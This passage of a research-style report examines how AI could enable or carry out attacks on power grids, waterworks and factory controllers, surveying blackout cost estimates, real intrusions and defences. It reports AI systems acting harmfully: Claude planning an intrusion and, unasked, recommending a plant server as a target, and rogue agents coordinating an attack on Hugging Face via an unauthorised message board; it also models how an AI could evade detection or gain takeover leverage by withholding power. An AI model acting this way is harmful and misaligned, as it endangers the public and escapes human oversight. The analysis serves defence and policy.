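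Staff drove to the Ukrainian substations and closed the breakers by hand. According to the lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026), the outages lasted one to six hours. If every customer had lost power for six hours, the total would be about 56,000 customer-days, or 140,000 person-days, and GovAI's blackout would be 5,000 times as large. If the average was three hours, it would be 10,000 times as large. GovAI's comparison therefore holds for either duration. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, although the power companies probably considered it more serious.

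GovAI examined two routes to the larger blackout. An attacker could damage critical equipment, keeping the power off until it is repaired, or trigger a cascade and then stop operators from restoring power. The 2003 blackout suggests that preventing restoration is difficult, because a cascade by itself lasts a day or two. The intruders in Ukraine tried to delay recovery by disabling computers, but workers were able to restore power without them.

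Neither route turned out to have a single narrow technical bottleneck. GovAI considers the binding constraint to be the ability to coordinate diverse skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The Ukrainian case supports this, even though it involved only three companies. SANS and E-ISAC were more impressed by the intruders' long reconnaissance and synchronised attack on several sites than by their tools. Knake likewise judged, in the Council on Foreign Relations memorandum *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, that a successful attack would be extremely difficult but possible with months of planning and significant resources.

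Others think a few targets would be enough. The Washington Free Beacon opinion column *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* quotes Jon Wellinghoff, a former chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), as claiming that the loss of nine substations could black out the whole country for more than a year and a half. The column doesn't explain the calculation, which assumes the substations are lost, or address whether a cyberattack could keep them out of action for that long.

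### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), a stress test for insurers, describes a small team's attack on the US power grid. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, produced it with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies and calls the event improbable but technologically possible. In the scenario, a group hires programmers, who spend many months getting malicious software into more than 100 sites. Protective relays prevent damage at 57 per cent of the infected control rooms, but the attackers still gain control of over 70 generators and damage 50 of them one day in July.

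In the Lloyd's scenario, hackers cut power to 93 million people across fifteen states, New York City and Washington DC. Half of the power returns within three days, but some areas have none for up to two weeks, and repairs take a year. Nobody ever identifies the attackers. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's puts the cost at $243 billion, and at over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, in which the hackers disable twice as many generators.

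These figures imply a much higher cost per person for each day without power. Fortune puts the blackout at about four days, or 372 million person-days at roughly $650 each. Even if half the people waited three days and the other half two weeks, the cost would be about $300 per person-day. Lloyd's counts damaged equipment, lost sales and supply-chain disruption, some of it far outside the blackout area, and GovAI may count less. At Lloyd's rates, causing $100 billion of damage would take between a fifth and a half of the person-days that GovAI estimates, which is still over a thousand times the Ukrainian total.

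| Event | People without power | Time without power | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | about 560,000 | up to 6 hours | up to 140,000 |
| North American blackout, 2003 (accident) | about 50 million | 1 day, assumed average | 50 million |
| Lloyd's scenario | 93 million | about 4 days | 372 million |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | about 100 million | about 7 days | 700 million |

The two studies differ most in how many people the attack needs. In the Lloyd's scenario, one piece of software spreads through many control rooms, so a few programmers are enough. GovAI expects an attacker to need many different abilities. The real grid has thousands of utilities with different equipment. According to the Free Beacon column, this variety has protected the grid because an attacker needed detailed knowledge of systems at many companies. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a threat model on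 the forum LessWrong, extended the Lloyd's scenario to three attacks costing $100 billion or more. Its author called the conclusions tentative and asked experts for corrections.

### An attacker with many copies

An AI that could run many copies of itself might get around GovAI's constraint. A state that wants to attack 200 sites has to recruit specialists, train them and keep them all quiet. An AI that had learned to do the work could assign a copy to each site, limited only by its computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects AI programs to search tirelessly for weaknesses and coordinate attacks on multiple targets at once. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), which draws on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, raises a similar concern that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by making existing tools faster and more numerous.

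There is already some evidence of AI systems coordinating an attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* recounts that rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. However, dividing up an attack on one software company is much easier than learning the equipment of 200 substations, where a copy's mistake could trip a relay and alert the staff.

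Secrecy is harder for copies to provide. Suppose an attacker needs to stay hidden at n sites, and each site has a probability p of discovering the intrusion before the day of the attack. If the sites discover it independently, the probability that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who prepares 100 sites, with a 1 per cent chance of discovery at each, has a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden at all of them. If the chance of discovery at each site is 5 per cent, that falls to 0.6 per cent. An AI with many copies could prepare all the sites at the same time, which would give utilities less time to notice. But copies of one AI would probably work in similar ways, so every other utility could learn what to look for from a single discovery.

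That protection only works if utilities warn each other. In the Lloyd's scenario, several companies notice unusual traffic, assume it's a fault and clean the affected computers. They don't tell the others, partly to protect their reputations. Monitoring and prompt warnings help more against an attacker who needs to compromise 100 sites than against one who needs a single site. They could preserve part of GovAI's constraint even if AI made skilled labour nearly free. Without them, the constraint seems to apply only to human attackers, and autonomous AI could soon make it obsolete.

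### Retaliation and the $10 billion threshold

According to GovAI, the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside of war. Carnegie Mellon University researchers write that Chinese operatives have already infiltrated the American grid and are embedding tools for use in a conflict. The United States had still avoided a large-scale breach of the grid as of March 2026, when McDonnell interviewed the acting undersecretary of energy for *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

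*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorists and other small groups are less accountable than states and may be less afraid of retaliation. The threat of retaliation also works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and AI may make that harder. RAND has run an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with participants playing senior American security officials. It opens with a massive cyberattack, and participants have to advise the president on a response while the government struggles to identify the attacker.

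An AI acting for itself would be even harder to deter. People could threaten to shut down its data centres, but they would presumably do that to any AI they knew to be hostile, whether or not it had attacked the grid, so the threat wouldn't discourage an attack. An AI that expected people to discover its hostility soon might even attack sooner. To deter it, people would need to threaten something they could credibly promise to leave alone if the AI held back, and it is unclear what that would be.

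An AI's own dependence on the grid may restrain it more, but mainly from wrecking equipment. A blackout that it could end would harm it less, and data centres with their own generators could keep running until the fuel ran out. The second of GovAI's two routes therefore seems more relevant to AI takeover, because an attacker that can keep the power off without destroying anything can offer to turn it back on.

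GovAI studied people misusing AI, and it concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards. An AI that let unskilled people carry out the attack would likely pose worse risks in other fields. If the AI only helped top-tier states, the effect on risk would be unclear, since the threat of retaliation already restrains them. GovAI finds that a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier and suggests that it may be a more useful basis for thresholds.

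At GovAI's cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, which is close to the size of the 2003 blackout. The official inquiry estimated that blackout's US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. So an attacker might cause $10 billion of damage with one large cascade, without trying to prolong the blackout. That would match the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, GovAI research fellow John Halstead tentatively calls NotPetya the most expensive cyberattack so far. He cites it as a reason to stay calm about AI and cyberattacks, since damage on that scale does not change the world.

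Retaliation is also less certain at this level. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attacker who wants to inflict billions in losses while staying below the point at which the United States would unequivocally retaliate. In one of its cases, about 1 million customers lose power. The lower threshold is therefore closer to attacks that someone might attempt. For AI takeover, dollar losses are an imperfect measure at either level, because an AI that could switch off one city at will might have more leverage over a government than one that had caused a single, costlier blackout.

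### A British plant and the sites below the threshold

Attackers have already shut down at least one small power plant. The Telegraph and the Financial Times reported that hackers linked to Iran had forced a British generator offline for four days in July 2026, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, acknowledged the incident but did not say who was behind it, or when and where it happened. The Jerusalem Post reported that he described the generator as "tiny" and wrote that nobody had lost power. The four-day duration and the Iranian link therefore rest on press reports.

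Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks said in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that he had medium confidence that the same group was behind that summer's attacks on American waterworks. The larger grid easily covered the loss of the plant. The plant's size is more worrying, because it was small enough to escape much official attention. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* said it was far below the size at which important generators must legally report cyber activity. An attacker who needed many plants could look for others this small.

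American rules have had a similar weakness. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. They cover the high-voltage network and larger power stations, with the strictest requirements for the sites whose loss would matter most. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that FERC's threshold for applying the full set of standards was based on an analysis that did not consider a coordinated attack on dispersed targets. Such an attack could hit several sites that each fall below the threshold.

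The standards have since become stricter. In June 2025, FERC approved one that requires operators of the more important sites to watch for intruders inside their networks as well as at the edge. That September, it proposed to approve NERC's stronger rules for smaller sites, written with coordinated attacks in mind. These measures raise p in the formula above. They don't cover most local distribution companies, the kind that the intruders attacked in Ukraine, because states largely regulate those. Carnegie Mellon's researchers estimate that only 10 to 20 per cent of the electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight.

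Extending the full standards to every small utility would close the gap, but many could hardly afford to comply. The federal government has offered help instead. According to S&P Global, an executive order of June 2026 set up a channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to fix weaknesses before attackers use them, and directed agencies to make AI security tools available to local utilities. The tools could help small utilities find intruders, provided they have someone to install them and read the alerts.

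### Spare transformers and islands

Spare transformers would shorten the blackout if an attacker damaged transformers, but not if an intruder kept switching off undamaged equipment. Suppose 100 million people lost power and half could not get it back without new transformers. If spares and crews cut their wait from 14 days to 4, the blackout would shrink by 500 million person-days. A spare has to match the transformer it replaces, and many large transformers are made to order. Utilities can share a stock of common designs, but each spare is expensive and may sit unused for decades.

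Splitting the grid into islands can help against both routes. When a fault begins to spread, operators or automatic relays disconnect regions from one another, and each region balances its own supply and demand. This limits how many people lose power in one cascade. After a blackout, engineers can restart several islands at once and join them later. In *Surfing the Wave*, a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton (2025) sees the spread of small generators and batteries as an opportunity, because an attacker would have to hit more targets.

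Regions save money by sharing reserves and importing cheap power, so a region that can run as an island needs more generators and batteries than it would use in normal times. The switches that separate it must also work when an intruder controls the main network, which requires local controls and trained staff. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and as a source of resilience after an attack. If utilities replaced these operators with AI, an island could lose the staff it depends on.

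### Batteries and solar inverters

Small generators and batteries are separate targets only if separate systems control them. A solar panel or battery connects to the grid through an inverter, which converts direct current into the grid's alternating current. Many inverters also connect to their maker's server for monitoring and updates, so thousands of them can form a fleet, like the robotaxis. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, cites a December 2025 attack in Poland in which intruders tried to disrupt energy systems through this kind of distributed equipment.

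Gridlock, a security firm, has modelled attacks on large batteries. It estimates that compromising about 400 units, 29 per cent of British battery capacity, could black out the whole country at a cost of £2 billion to £10 billion, according to Batteries International. At GovAI's cost per person-day, that corresponds to an outage of 7 to 34 hours for 67 million people. Gridlock's estimate for Texas is $12 billion to $65 billion. Security firms benefit from alarming numbers, so these are best treated as upper estimates until someone independent repeats the work, but both ranges reach GovAI's lower threshold. If the batteries shared one control platform, an attacker might need to break into only that platform.

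Better security at the maker would help more than asking homeowners to protect their own batteries. Staged updates and a safe response to a lost connection would work here, as with robotaxis, and the maker can also require two people to approve each update. A hardware limit could also stop an inverter from changing its output too abruptly, whatever command it received. But grid operators pay for battery services partly because batteries can respond within a fraction of a second, so a strict limit would make them less valuable.

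A deployment limit could cap the capacity any one platform controls. If no platform had more than 5 per cent of British battery capacity, an attacker would have to break into at least six to reach Gridlock's 29 per cent. The cap would also limit what an AI could do if a maker had put it in charge of a platform, whereas better passwords would not. Buyers would have less choice, and makers that reached the cap would have to stop selling or hand control of some batteries to a competitor.

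The American government has instead focused on where equipment comes from. President Trump declared a national emergency on 26 August 2026 over foreign-made grid equipment and software that could enable sabotage, according to Rankiteo's *An AI cyberattack could turn off America's lights*. Restrictions on foreign suppliers could keep out equipment that a hostile state had tampered with, but they would not stop one American company from controlling a very large fleet of batteries. An AI would gain as much by taking over that fleet as by taking over one controlled by a foreign company.

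## AI-assisted attacks on waterworks and factory controllers

An attacker who wants to disrupt physical equipment first has to find it, and many people who break into office networks wouldn't recognise a link to a plant's pumps. In January 2026, a commercial AI model identified such a link for an intruder at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, though the intruder hadn't asked it to look for one.

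### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into the utility and 11 Mexican government organisations, and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the intruder's working files in late February and asked Dragos to examine those that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

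A person set the tasks and told the AI models what had worked. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. It planned the intrusion, wrote the tools, and repaired them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and turned it into reports in Spanish. Claude's main program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all of which used publicly available techniques. Another program, for controlling the compromised computers remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos estimates that work that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

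The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passed data between the plant's equipment and the office and had a web page for monitoring and controlling that equipment. It identified the server as a route towards the plant, rated it as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not specifically asked it to look for operational technology. A person could have learned the same thing by looking up the product's name, but only if they had thought to do so.

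The attempt failed at the login page, which required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds. None worked, and the intruder went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the control systems. It is unclear how much access a correct guess would have given the intruder, because the controllers behind the server may have had their own protections.

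Dragos concludes that defences which only try to keep intruders out will become less effective, and that plants also need to monitor their operational technology (OT) networks. But Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, and in Monterrey keeping the intruder out was what worked. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* also makes a stronger argument, that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about OT, and that AI can steer the first group towards plants. If one office intruder in a hundred now tries to reach the plant and AI raised that to one in ten, utilities would face ten times as many attempts from the same number of attackers.

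In May 2026, Dragos also reported that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it judged that the models then available gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. By August, American agencies were describing attackers who used AI to write tools for one make of controller.

### The July attacks on American waterworks

The attackers who did disrupt waterworks that summer may not have needed AI. An operator in Braham, Minnesota, arrived one Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. Officials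 in Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, found that intruders had got into controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The officials disconnected the controllers from the mobile phone network and had the equipment run by hand until the breach was dealt with.

State officials counted more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota, and Michigan reported attacks on nine systems but said all were operating safely. In a notice of 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees American drinking water, confirmed that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July and that some incidents had degraded water operations. The notice doesn't name the states or link its cases to Minnesota, although the dates and the type of attack match.

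According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites. The federal statement quoted in Municipal Sewer & Water (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a short stoppage can make water unsafe even after the pumps restart. According to an email quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the lockouts have led to boil-water notices and forced utilities to run equipment by hand for sustained periods.

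Several officials told reporters that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, 2026). The federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August, when the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) appeared. The suspicion is plausible because the EPA (2026) and other agencies had warned in April about Iranian-affiliated attacks on waterworks' controllers.

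A worse attack was possible. On 22 July, CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered controllers' programs in a way that let equipment enter an unsafe state while operators' screens looked normal. Such tampering could, for example, lead to dangerous levels of chemicals in the water that an operator might not notice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. No agency appears to have confirmed that it poisoned anyone's water in July.

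No agency has confirmed that AI played a part in the July attacks, but they weaken one reason to think that separate waterworks are safer from AI takeover than a fleet of vehicles. Each town has its own pumps and programs, but the FBI had seen this behaviour only on two models of controller, both made by Rockwell Automation. An intruder who only wants to lock operators out can repeat the attack wherever a town has connected one of those models to the internet, without learning anything about the waterworks behind it. Controlling the pumps well enough to overfill a tank, or to hide what is happening, would presumably take more work at each site.

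### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) reports that attackers are using AI to write programs that look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a Siemens controller's memory, settings and control program. The attackers search for controllers that are reachable from the internet, poorly protected or running outdated software. Their main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

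The agencies have observed attackers exploring American installations, testing their tools, and reading and writing data on controllers. They assess that the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. They list stopped production, damaged equipment and injured workers only as harms that unauthorised access could cause. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destruction.

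According to the agencies, AI mainly reduces the expertise and time needed to produce a working tool. Defenders already know about the vulnerabilities. The agencies don't explain in the advisory how they can tell that AI wrote the scripts, or how much worse the attackers would have done without AI. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers are using AI this way, but weak evidence of how much difference AI makes.

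The most worrying detail is that the list of targeted models includes Siemens controllers that run safety functions, such as emergency shutdowns. An intruder who could change both the process and the program meant to shut it down would have a much better chance of causing physical damage.

### Agentic attack frameworks

By autumn, attackers had moved from asking AI for scripts to having it carry out whole intrusions. They did this with agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let a language model run many stages of an attack, from finding a way in to taking data, with little human help. On 30 November 2026, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. According to MeriTalk, which quotes the alert, CISA didn't give the number. CISA says the frameworks use the same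 methods and exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but let attackers work faster and against more targets.

An FBI alert of 13 November describes one of them, ARTEX, in more detail. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in energy, manufacturing and other sectors. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. The harms the alert describes are stolen data and compromised backups, including access to more than 2,250 customers through one backup service. Neither alert, as these outlets report them, describes an ARTEX attack that reached a pump or a production line.

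ARTEX's developer took down the original code in October, but copies kept spreading, and researchers found more than 1,600 exposed installations by early November. The framework can use models from many suppliers, and the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models that didn't refuse requests presented as security tests. An American AI company can close an attacker's account, as one could have done in Monterrey, but the attacker can then switch to another model. Waterworks therefore can't rely on AI companies to keep attackers from using such tools against them.

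The frameworks have a weakness that defenders can use. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre notes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that they currently prefer speed to stealth, so they are likely to stumble into decoys and tripwires. Being noisy may still be a good trade for the attacker. Suppose a careful human has a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day and needs 90 days. The probability of staying hidden throughout is

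0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An agent that has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered in a day, and finishes in one day, stays hidden 80 per cent of the time. That is twice as often as a slower intruder who is harder to notice on any given day but stays hidden only 40 per cent of the time overall. These numbers are only illustrative, and an attack on physical equipment may need knowledge of the plant that no agent can gather in a day. But a higher daily chance of noticing an intruder doesn't necessarily protect a plant if the intruder finishes sooner.

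Detecting an attack also isn't enough if nobody is allowed to respond. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in the same article that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who is authorised to contain an attack. This costs almost nothing, and at a small waterworks it could let the operator on duty disconnect a pump without asking the mayor.

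### People directed every attack

None of these incidents shows that an AI would attack infrastructure for its own purposes. In Monterrey, Claude suggested the plant as a target, but a person had told it to look for whatever was worth attacking, and that person lost interest after the password guesses failed. Because a person made that choice, the case doesn't show whether an AI that wanted control of the pumps would have persisted or judged the target worthless. The rogue agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence of what AI systems might do without instructions, but their target was a software company.

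The incidents also don't show that an AI could keep control of a plant. The attackers in July locked operators out, and staff responded by disconnecting the controllers and working by hand. Braham's plant was running again after 90 minutes, and its tower could normally supply the town for about two days. To have leverage over Braham, an attacker would have needed to keep the pumps off for days while people with access to the building tried to start them. Attacks on hundreds of towns at once might leave some without enough trained staff, but attacking 30 at once didn't come close to doing so.

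No AI system seems to have had authorised control of a machine in any of these cases, so they are all evidence about unauthorised control. They mostly show people using AI to do familiar things sooner. Laboratory tests are better suited to showing whether an AI could disrupt a physical process without a person guiding it.

### What a stopped factory costs

None of the controller campaigns is known to have stopped a factory, but an attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shows how expensive a stoppage can be. JLR shut down its computer systems at the start of September 2025 to contain an intrusion, and its British factories made no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body that grades cyber incidents for the insurance industry, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of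 them suppliers with no other buyer for their parts.

That is about £380 million for each week of stoppage, though some of the cost came later, as production slowly recovered. The attack hit only one company, but the total of roughly $2.5 billion is a quarter of the lower threshold that GovAI suggests for attacks on the power grid. The centre warned that its estimate would rise if the attack turned out to have significantly affected JLR's operational technology.

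AI is not publicly known to have played a part in the JLR attack. The attackers didn't need to take over any robots, since a modern car factory can't run for long without the office systems that order parts and track vehicles. Segmentation might have let JLR keep more of its systems running, but the factories would still have depended on those office systems. An AI could withhold a factory's output by attacking the same kind of systems, but it would need control of the machines to make the factory produce something else.

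### Which defences would have mattered

The table ranks six defences roughly by how much protection they offer for the money. Costs vary greatly between plants, so a utility with newer equipment might choose a different order.

| Defence | Monterrey | July water attacks | Siemens campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the internet | Little help, as the intruder came through the office | Would probably have stopped most of them | Removes the easiest targets |
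| Strong authentication | The password held | Would have helped where passwords were weak | Blocks simple logins, but not every known flaw |
| Physical key switches | Might have protected programs behind the gateway | Might have protected control programs | Can protect programs, but not all stored values |
| Segmentation | Could have kept the intruder from the gateway | Little help where a controller had its own internet link | Limits access from a compromised office |
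| Independent safety devices | The attack never got that far | Could have prevented some flooding | Would limit damage |
| One-way links | Would have blocked commands from the office | Little help where a controller had its own internet link | Blocks one route from the office |

**Taking controllers off the internet** comes first because it removes the attacker's easiest route at little expense. The hackers in Minnesota reportedly reached controllers that communicated directly over the internet (Fortune, 2026). A utility can close that route by unplugging a modem or changing a firewall rule. Someone then has to drive to a remote pumping station to check it, or the utility has to pay for a protected connection that identifies staff before letting them through.

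**Strong authentication** begins with replacing the manufacturer's default password, a step CISA found some utilities had never taken. The Siemens advisory also recommends multi-factor authentication for all remote access, so that a stolen or guessed password isn't enough. Many old controllers don't support multi-factor authentication. The utility can instead put the check on a newer device in front of them, but must then make sure nobody can bypass that device.

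**A physical key switch** on the front of a controller determines whether anyone can change its program over the network. With the key in the "run" position, a typical controller keeps running its existing program and rejects a new one. In March 2026, the Virginia Department of Health (2026) passed on an EPA alert telling waterworks to keep their controllers in this mode. Where the switch exists, using it adds no expense beyond a site visit whenever an engineer needs to update the program. It doesn't usually stop someone changing a target level or switching a pump off, and it may not have stopped the changes to passwords and addresses in July. But because software can't turn the key, a utility could put an AI agent in charge of its pumps and let it choose water levels without letting it rewrite the limits in the controller's program.

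**Segmentation** takes more work because engineers have to review every connection between the office and the plant. The Siemens advisory recommends a buffer network between the two, so they can exchange data without connecting directly. In Monterrey, the server Claude found was reachable from the compromised office network. If the utility had allowed only a few named computers to reach it, the intruder would probably have had to take over one of those first. Segmentation also has to be maintained, since every new supplier or piece of software gives someone a reason to add an exception.

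Independent safety devices, such as relief valves and float switches, work whatever the controller's program says, and a pressure gauge wired separately from the controller can reveal a problem that a tampered screen hides. Braham's water tower similarly protected the supply, because gravity kept the water flowing when the pump stopped. The tower gave the staff time, but they and their backup also deserve credit for saving the town, which the headline of *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) gives to the tower alone. Building a tower only for security would be extremely expensive, but Braham already needed one for other reasons. Valves and gauges are cheap enough to add to the most dangerous parts of a plant.

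**One-way links** give the strongest protection of any connection between office and plant. The plant has a transmitter and the office has only a receiver, so the office can get readings but can't send commands. The Siemens advisory suggests these links for the servers that store a plant's historical data. They come last here because they need special hardware and staff can no longer fix anything from the office. They suit a utility that wants AI to study its data but not run its equipment. The AI could recommend a new pump schedule, but a person would have to enter it, and no software update could remove that restriction.

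Backups deserve more attention than most of these lists give them. Braham could restart its plant quickly because it had a clean copy of the affected system. The Siemens advisory recommends that operators compare their controllers' software with a trusted copy. This comparison can also expose the kind of hidden change CISA warned about on 22 July. The copy must be stored where the intruder can't alter it.

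### Why small utilities lack them

The cheapest of these measures have been standard advice for years, but waterworks still hadn't adopted them in July. Fortune notes that much of their equipment is decades old and may not support modern security features, and that utilities put off updates to avoid interrupting the water supply. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI adds that small utilities have few cybersecurity staff and little money.

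Many utilities hire outside contractors to install and maintain their controllers. The Siemens advisory warns that these contractors may have remote access that leaves equipment exposed without the owner realising it. For example, a modem installed to save the contractor a trip may not appear in the utility's records. A utility would therefore benefit from listing every controller and every way to reach it before buying anything.

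Small towns may also have assumed that nobody would bother to attack them. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but cheap AI agents can now examine everyone closely. He recommends removing any connection, feature or supplier access that an organisation can't justify keeping. This suits small utilities better than most security advice because it gives them less to look after.

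Money would still help, and experts in the ASIS International article want grants as well as stronger controls. But some of the organisations asking for more spending would benefit from it. The OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that lobbies American policymakers, counts Claroty and Nozomi Networks among its founders. Both sell OT monitoring, and the Siemens advisory lists them, along with Dragos, as examples of suitable suppliers. Monitoring is useful, particularly against tampering that operators can't see on their screens. But a town whose pump controller is still on the open internet with its original password should fix that first. A grant that pays a technician to visit fifty such towns would probably do more good than one that buys monitoring systems for a few of them.

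## Tests of whether AI agents can cause physical effects

In the attacks on waterworks and factories, a person set the goals and decided when to give up. Laboratory tests can show how far an AI agent gets without that help. Researchers give the agent an objective on a network they own and record what it achieves. A physical attack has roughly four stages: planning, gaining access to the control system, disrupting the process briefly, and keeping it disrupted. AI models score highest on planning, the stage that matters least on its own.

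### Planning from supplied information

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. It tested ten unnamed models, six of them frontier models (the most capable available) and four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Frenos told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the objective. The model had to connect these into a step-by-step plan, which counted as a success if it would have reached the objective in a simulation.

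Three frontier models succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts, but the other three succeeded in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, also reports that the best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. Frenos ran 16,980 tests in all, which Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulated runs. If Frenos divided the plans equally among the models, each model's score is based on 252 plans.

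The models are anonymous, so people outside Frenos can't tell whether the weaker frontier models were older, less capable or more likely to refuse. Frenos's co-founder told Sabin that the researchers used a relatively simple setup, so better software around the models might have raised the scores.

Producing a plan from supplied information is much weaker evidence than causing a physical effect. A real attacker has to discover most of what Frenos provided, and one wrong fact can ruin the plan. Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. It also said the study doesn't show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

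Small errors add up during execution, too. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each works 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten work is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the agent notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 0.98. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than planning well, and a score for finished plans doesn't measure recovery. At a live plant, however, a failed step might alert the staff or trip a safety device, so the agent might not get a second try.

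Frenos sells security products, so it benefits when infrastructure operators find its results alarming. But a separate report, covered by Jones (2026) in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, had a similar finding. It showed that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that waterworks use.

Attackers also need to make sense of what they find on an industrial network, and AI was already good at this in 2025. That October, Dragos ran a 48-hour contest in which more than 1,000 teams solved security puzzles by examining recorded network traffic, event logs and malicious programs. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI, an AI agent from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 32 of the 34 puzzles, briefly led after seven hours, and came sixth. The top three human teams each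 solved 33. CAI's makers stopped it after 24 hours, but with more time it would probably have solved at most one more puzzle, because nobody solved the other one it missed.

People fetched the puzzles for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it small hints, and it used every official hint available. Its developers also wrote the account of its performance. The larger limitation is that the contest involved files and recordings, with no live machine to control. The same skills help defenders investigate break-ins, so the result provides little evidence about whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

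### Reaching the control system

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated network called Cooling Tower to see whether an agent can complete a multi-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary office systems before reaching the control system. It succeeds only if it completes the whole attack, which has seven steps according to The Decoder.

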